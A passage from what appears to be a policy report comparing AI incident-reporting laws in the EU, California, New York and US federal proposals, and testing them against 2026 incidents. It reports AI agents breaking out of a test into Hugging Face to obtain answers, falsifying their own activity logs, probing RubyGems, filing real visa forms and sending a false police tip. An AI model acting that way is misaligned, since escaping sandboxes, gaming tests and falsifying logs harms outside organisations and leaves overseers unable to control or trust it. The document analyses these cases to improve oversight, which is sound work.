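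The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors or unexpected use. On this point the European duty is narrower than the American device rule, which includes user error. A provider must still report harm from misuse that it could reasonably have foreseen. A radiologist who trusts the software too much is probably making a foreseeable mistake, but the provider is the first to decide whether it was foreseeable.

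Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts a person in hospital, as well as psychological illness that stops someone from functioning day to day. Damage to property should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price to meet the threshold. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it destroys records that nobody can reconstruct or equipment that takes years to replace. A day-long blackout that leaves the grid intact would therefore not count as irreversible, though any death it caused would be reportable.

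Breaches of fundamental rights are the hardest category, because Article 3(49) does not say they must be serious. Read literally, it would require a report for one unlawful rejection by a hiring tool. The draft avoids this by limiting the duty to breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale", such as when a credit-scoring system excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Yet its section on causation gives an example of indirect harm in which a bank refuses a single person a loan after a wrong score.

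The narrower reading would spare authorities many reports of minor cases, but the duty to report would then apply only after somebody had found the pattern. Each employer sees only its own applicants. The provider may be the only party able to compare results across employers, and Article 73 alone does not require it to do so.

### What happens after a report

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, changes to log files and disabling monitoring tools among the alterations to consider. A company can still repair a dangerous fault quickly if it gives notice first. This requirement helps preserve the technical evidence that Dixon and Frase wanted from an AI flight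 recorder. Neither state law has an equivalent clause in its reporting rules.

The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately, even if it takes no action. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority informs the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as equality regulators. Article 73 does not provide for a public database like MAUDE, so researchers could not study individual reports.

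A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, also has reporting duties. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another day, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The 24-hour deadline is stricter than the American device rule, which gives hospitals ten working days, but it makes sense because deployers often learn of the harm first.

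Article 73 does not list what a report must contain, but the Commission published a draft form with its guidance. Member states set the penalties for breaches that their own authorities handle.

### Overlap with device and infrastructure law

Many providers already report to another regulator. To prevent duplicate reports, Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to providers of certain other high-risk systems if another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on them.

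In the hospital example, the company would have to report the missed tumour under the Medical Device Regulation but not under the AI Act. It might also have to report under the AI Act if the software missed far more tumours in patients of one ethnic group. For medical devices, the AI Act therefore adds a reporting duty only for the harms that individual complaints are least likely to uncover. The Commission has not yet explained how this would work, and its draft contains only a placeholder for the medical device example.

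The draft is less coherent on infrastructure. Two EU directives already require operators of essential services, such as electricity and water companies, to notify authorities of major disruptions within 24 hours. The draft concludes that AI used to manage these services requires a report under the AI Act only when it breaches fundamental rights, for example by cutting power to poor districts first. If so, the two-day deadline for infrastructure would rarely apply to the systems most likely to disrupt it. But elsewhere the draft states that an irreversible disruption reported under one of those directives should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

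The draft's exemption also seems broader than the law allows. Article 73 exempts a system only if its *provider* has an equivalent reporting duty, and a software firm that sells to a water company may have none. The final guidance should settle this, because under the draft the utility and its supplier could each plausibly conclude that the other has to report.

Cars, aircraft and ships have their own EU safety laws, and Article 73 does not apply to AI built into them. The AI Act would therefore not require a report of a robotaxi crash in Europe.

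### The delay to 2027 and 2028

In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these rules apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

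The postponement does not mention Article 73, so the reporting duty formally took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 there should be no high-risk systems for the duty to cover. Pinsent Masons accordingly counted incident reporting among the delayed rules. A cautious provider might report a death anyway, but an authority would struggle to punish one that did not.

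A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Developers update software constantly, so the number of older systems covered will depend heavily on which changes count as significant. The exemption also gives providers some reason to release products before the deadline and keep later changes small. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

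The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. If the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider normally reports to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The same applies to high-risk AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. For example, if a hiring tool covered by these rules harms applicants in Poland and its American provider has its legal representative in Ireland, this clause requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Polish one.

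In these cases the AI Office can fine a provider for breaching any part of the Act that applies to it, including Article 73. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus removed the direct reporting duty for industrial machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect Article 73, and these requirements must apply by August 2, 2028.

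### General-purpose models in the European Union

A separate duty covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

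Article 55 contains no deadlines. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with a procedure that companies can voluntarily sign up to. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them, so the Commission has issued guidelines on how it applies the term to models.

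act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

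For deaths and disruptions of infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough.

The five-day category goes beyond the harms in Article 3(49). If a thief copied a model's weights, a signatory would have to report the theft within five days, even if nobody had yet misused the weights and no person, building or power station had been harmed. After such a theft, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or control who uses it.

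The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The provider must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns from the provider's post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses. A provider may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident. Providers must keep their records for at least five years.

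The EU's procedure is the most thorough in any of the AI laws. Its requirement for near-miss data is particularly useful, although it applies only after a serious incident. The staged reports suit AI because a provider may know within two days that something went wrong but need weeks to find out why. A small flaw is that the Commission's form has no field stating whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The law firm act legal would have expected one, and an official comparing successive versions would need it.

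The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must monitor news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users, outside parties and companies that build on their models a clear way to report incidents. Otherwise, a provider may never hear of harm that occurs in another company's product.

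act legal notes the Commission's position that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. A provider that breaches Article 55 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Whether the definition will cover the incidents that matter most is also in dispute, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that some future ones may not be reportable.

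### California's SB 53

California's law is narrower and aimed at disasters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, covers frontier developers and sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's. Developers above it must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
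- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control.

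The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up case by case. If a chatbot's advice contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the developer would not have to report any of them under SB 53. California regulates companion chatbots separately, under SB 243.

Only the clause on deception can require a report when nobody has been harmed. It applies only if the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and the developer judges that it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The theft of a model's weights is not reportable until somebody is hurt, and by then the state has lost its chance to prepare. The legislature was apparently aware of a broader option, because the same bill's whistleblower protections use a definition that includes thefts causing only property damage. That definition would still not cover a theft that has yet to cause harm.

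Developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

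Under SB 53's reporting section, a developer could file a few accurate sentences, discover the most important fact a week later, and have no duty to pass it on. This makes an omission like Cruise's easy. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a report the developer knew was misleading when it filed it.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Companies often use their most capable models before releasing them, so the state may learn from these summaries about dangers that the public could not have noticed. But the state receives summaries of the companies' own assessments, not records of what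 the models did.

The summaries and incident reports are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models of this size, so a useful description of an incident may reveal which company was responsible.

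Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and the public can report incidents. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's. Bommasani and colleagues wanted public reporting alongside a short list of reportable harms, and leaving the review of public reports optional weakens the first of these.

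They also advised reviewing the list often. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, but not its definition of a critical safety incident.

A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, each violation would bring a penalty of at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report the same incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

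### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature repealed an earlier version and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law, so older summaries of the act are unreliable. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. A theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone is therefore not reportable in New York either.

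The main difference is New York's shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The reasonable-belief condition may matter more than the shorter deadline. In California, a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation was complete, whereas in New York the facts it already had could start the 72 hours. As in California, the developer must disclose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

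Reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Its online portal opened on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that cites the governor's office. Large developers register through the portal. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), they also need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they must renew it every two years. New York will therefore have a list of the large companies that must report to it.

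The contents of a report are the same as in California, and amendments are again optional. New York's public-records law does not apply to the reports, but the office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Because the attorney general can sue a developer and may read its report, the developer's lawyers have good reason to keep it short.

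New York has more ways to improve its reporting rules than California does. Its office must agree to any change in the three-month schedule for summaries of internal risk. Starting in 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly public-safety report that includes any changes to the law it recommends. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. The office could use this power to require the updates that both states' laws leave optional.

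The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalties apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can seek them. The act gives injured people no right to sue over a violation.

### Federal bills

Congress has not required AI developers to report incidents, but two bills from 2026 would. Both would cover more incidents than the state laws do.

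Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to notify the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering a dangerous incident. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. Reportable events include unauthorised access to model weights, threats involving weapons or cyberattacks, and attempts by a model to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

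Including attempts would cover near misses, but it could produce more reports than the department can read, particularly if the final text counts attempts that developers provoke in tests. Moran believes a bill limited to reporting has a better chance of bipartisan support than the broader draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released earlier that month.

On July 23, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, based on the core of their earlier draft. It would apply to every developer above 10^26 computing operations, whatever its revenue, and would require reports to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days allowed in the draft. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test, even if no one was hurt. This would include thefts of weights that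 neither state requires developers to report. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a model that briefly escapes a test environment would qualify.

A report must contain about as little as one in California: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Department of Commerce could require more through later regulations.

The original bill would have overridden the reporting rules of California, New York and a similar Illinois law. Trahan has since revised it, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws. Developers might then have to report the same incident to several governments. In preparation for this, California and New York let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule. New York, unlike California, would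 still require a copy of each report.

### Other countries

Laws elsewhere differ in what companies must report. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to tell the authorities about illegal content they discover, mainly to control speech rather than to learn about malfunctions. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and to submit the results to the science ministry, but it does not set a deadline for each incident. Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, is closer to the European approach and requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents.

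### The enacted duties compared

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider, or deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; irreversible disruption of infrastructure; breach of rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms and, under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Weight theft or loss of control that injures or kills; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California |
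| Who receives it | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some providers | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent |
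| Updates | Complete report if the first was incomplete | Under the Code, every 4 weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional | Optional |
| Contents | Draft form | Harm, events, evidence and response, then root cause and related patterns | Date, reason it qualifies, short statement, internal use or not | Same as California |
| Who may read it | National authorities and the Commission | AI Office and national authorities | State office, and other government bodies it chooses; yearly anonymised summary | Same as California, with the summary from 2028 |
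| Maximum penalty | Set by each member state; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

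## How the reporting rules handled the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had accessed other organisations' computers without permission. Few of these incidents caused the kinds of harm listed in the AI reporting laws, so the laws mostly did not require reports. The public learned of the incidents from companies' announcements, journalists and outside researchers.

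### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI made the break-in public in July and reported it to the EU's AI Office. It also let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate.

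OpenAI limited that investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore does not establish what the company knew and when, which a regulator would probably want to find out early on.

California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident are easy to rule out. There is no sign that anyone stole the weights of an OpenAI model, and the hack caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or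 bodily injury.

It is less clear whether the remaining category, deception of the developer, applied. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not their honesty. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer judges first whether it does.

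An earlier version of the bill might have covered the Hugging Face incident. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators had responded to opponents by narrowing "certain categories" of incident to those that result in harm. The analysis, written less than three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, does not name the categories. If loss of control was one of them, the earlier wording could have applied. The legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

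The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. But OpenAI's own models carried out this hack, so that explanation does not fit as it would if criminals had broken into OpenAI. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill and now want SB 53 strengthened. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the hack.

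New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, both effective in January 2027, would not have changed the outcome. They use essentially the same definition as California's, and no escape so far has clearly met it, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### The dispute over the EU definition

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the break-in arguably falls outside the AI Act's list of harms, because it did not injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

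Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable and warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta cite their article in support of the narrower reading, but that is not what the article concludes about Hugging Face. There are two plausible grounds for a duty to report. First, the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which could amount to serious harm to property if the damage was large enough. Second, the duty could rest on the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which gives serious cybersecurity breaches their own five-day deadline.

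Neither argument would cover an agent that escaped a test but did nothing destructive outside it, even if the failure of control was just as bad. Herbosch's warning therefore seems right regardless of who is correct about Hugging Face.

Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation could help settle whether the law required an incident report, since the Commission would have to show that it did in order to fine OpenAI for an inadequate one.

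### RubyGems and the German website

Independent researchers reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers believe the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

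It is unclear whether EU rules required OpenAI to file a report. The spokesperson confirmed that none exists, and Euractiv presents this as a failure to comply. But even on the researchers' account, the agents may only have attempted an attack, and an attempt that harms nobody is not a serious incident under the AI Act.

OpenAI also filed no report about another incident from May, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company interprets its reporting duty narrowly. That inference is reasonable, since OpenAI reported only the most serious of its known incidents and the Act's wording allows such a reading. But OpenAI also holds most of the records that would show whether the other incidents were serious.

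### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it was testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form submitted the real form instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

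In the other incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. The police complained that it took roughly two months to detect and report the tip.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. The deadlines in the AI laws start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would have sped up only the final step. Neither of Anthropic's incidents would have been reportable in California, and probably not in the EU either, because nobody was hurt. The tip was still a near miss in the usual sense, since it could have led officers to question or arrest an innocent person.

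After discovering that one of its agents had breached a portal for Australia's Medicare statistics, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

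When an AI agent has entered another organisation's systems, that organisation may need the warning most urgently. The AI laws require companies to report to government offices, so the victim may hear nothing until an official or the company decides to tell it.

### Control incidents and near misses

On October 16, three US agencies published voluntary guidance with definitions that suit these cases better: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

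A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies would not treat the result as primarily a control incident.

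The guidance distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. The two can overlap, as at Hugging Face, but an agent may also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm it should not control.

A *control near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. This is narrower than the usual meaning of near miss. Submitting the visa forms did no apparent harm, so it was a near miss in the usual sense. But it looks like a full control incident under the guidance, because the model had left its practice environment and submitted real forms. If a network block had stopped the model from reaching the real form, that would have been a control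 near-miss. Wei and Heim, who count both harm events and near misses as incidents, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU AI Act? | Under the federal definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | Control incident |
| RubyGems | Apparently not | Doubtful, and OpenAI filed no formal report | Depends on disputed facts |
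| Visa forms | No | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | Probably a control incident |

The federal definition does not depend on harm, so a company can recognise an incident before anyone is injured. The definition's weak point is the word "significant", which the guidance does not define. The definition also covers "implicit" policies, so an agent's edit to a file nobody asked it to touch might count as an incident. The agencies recommend that companies set their own criteria and severity scores, and they leave common scores for future work.

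A company can ignore all ten recommended practices without penalty. Three of the practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer explains that companies can send the three agencies information about incidents and near misses. The agencies also recommend tamper-resistant logs, which would have helped the Hugging Face investigators.

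### The White House's demand for disclosure

A week before the guidance appeared, the White House took a much firmer tone. Hoefer reports that its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to immediately report any incident involving their models and repair the harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility.

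No general federal law requires AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the rules that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. An AI agent that escapes a test without exposing such data or affecting investors may trigger neither rule.

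The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to Stan.

NIST is also continuing its work. In November it published the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work on evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users. That work may improve voluntary reports, but it does not require anyone to file one.

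### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI governance think tank, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which makes seven recommendations for closing these gaps. Each addresses a problem visible in the year's incidents.

| Recommendation | Problem in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An attempted attack that does no harm falls outside the current duties |
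| Cover training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation |
| Make it easier to attribute agents' actions | OpenAI and outside researchers disagree about what its agents did at RubyGems |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their logs |
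| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | EU rules do not make developers routinely share what they learn |

Independent investigation may be the most valuable of these, because a company's own account will probably focus on what its models did. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the break-in possible. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine much of that responsibility. OpenAI has since backed a provision in the FRONTIER Act for mandatory independent verification, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees'.

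### Would wider duties bring too many reports?

Before the summer's disclosures, AI companies had opposed mandatory reports of near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out its position in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published on May 12, 2026. The Forum would limit mandatory reports to precisely defined events and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also expects companies to share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

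Since March 2025, the Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements but does not describe them. Members have so far shared this information with each other, not with regulators or the organisations that an agent has affected. The RubyGems and German website incidents happened in the same month as the Forum's brief and did not become known until outsiders revealed them in September. This seriously weakens the case for relying on voluntary channels.

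The concern that regulators would receive too many reports is more persuasive for blocked attempts than for actual escapes. Besides the incidents at OpenAI and Google, Anthropic has reported that Claude models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The named cases from these three developers affected about a dozen outside organisations in 2026, a number any regulator could handle. But companies run many agents, and their controls may block minor violations every day.

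A sensible rule could have developers report each escape that reaches an outside system individually, and send periodic counts of blocked attempts with details of the most worrying ones. The FDA already accepts summaries of routine device malfunctions. Such a rule would meet most of the Forum's objection and still give regulators information about near misses.

The definition would also have to be simple. According to one proposal in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, companies will lose time deciding whether an event qualifies if the definition is too complicated. The proposal recommends notifying the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. The Forum, by contrast, wants deadlines that allow thorough analysis. A short first notice followed by a full analysis, as in the EU's Code, could meet both aims. The Medicare breach is a good reason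 to send the first notice without waiting for the full analysis.

Someone has to sort the incident reports, however an incident is defined. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists triage of incident information among the choices California must make early in carrying out SB 53. It also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which is unlikely under its current definition.

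Wider reporting duties on frontier developers would still miss agents that run on openly available models. This is partly why Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a self-spreading computer worm. Because anyone can run these models on their own machines, the developer might never learn of an attack.

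### The case for a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* limits the penalties or liability a company faces over what it reports. AI developers may need one because a candid incident report can contain evidence that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against them. As Hoefer points out, it can reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, would shield developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

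Companies' current liability is uncertain. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. But Merken and Scarcella suggest that prosecutors could argue a company recklessly allowed the misconduct, and that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that concealed known dangers. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration embraced legal liability in October as a way to enforce AI safety.

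Companies therefore have some reason to be guarded, but it is not clear that fear of lawsuits caused the 2026 delays. OpenAI notified Australia late and said it had waited to complete its investigation. Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police late mainly because its detection failed, which a safe harbour would not fix.

The safe harbour's effects depend largely on what it protects. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself in court but let them prove the same facts from logs, emails and testimony. Aviation's immunity rule protects pilots' reports in much this way. This would encourage candour with little harm to victims. Excusing the company for the incident itself would be much worse. Hugging Face could lose any claim to compensation because OpenAI had filed a report, and developers would have less reason to contain their agents.

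Protection should also depend on the report being truthful, complete and prompt. Otherwise it could protect a company like Cruise, which left the dragging out of its crash report. Promptness is the hardest condition to define. If the clock starts at detection, Anthropic's notice to the police might qualify even though the tip was more than two months old. But that rule would also protect a company that detects few incidents because it barely monitors its agents, so the safe harbour should also require a minimum standard of monitoring.

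The White House may already be moving towards leniency. In mid-November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The evidence is thin because Emergent is a software company and its post gives inconsistent dates for the meeting. Even if the account is accurate, a federal agency's promise not to penalise a company would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

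## How a company decides which events to report

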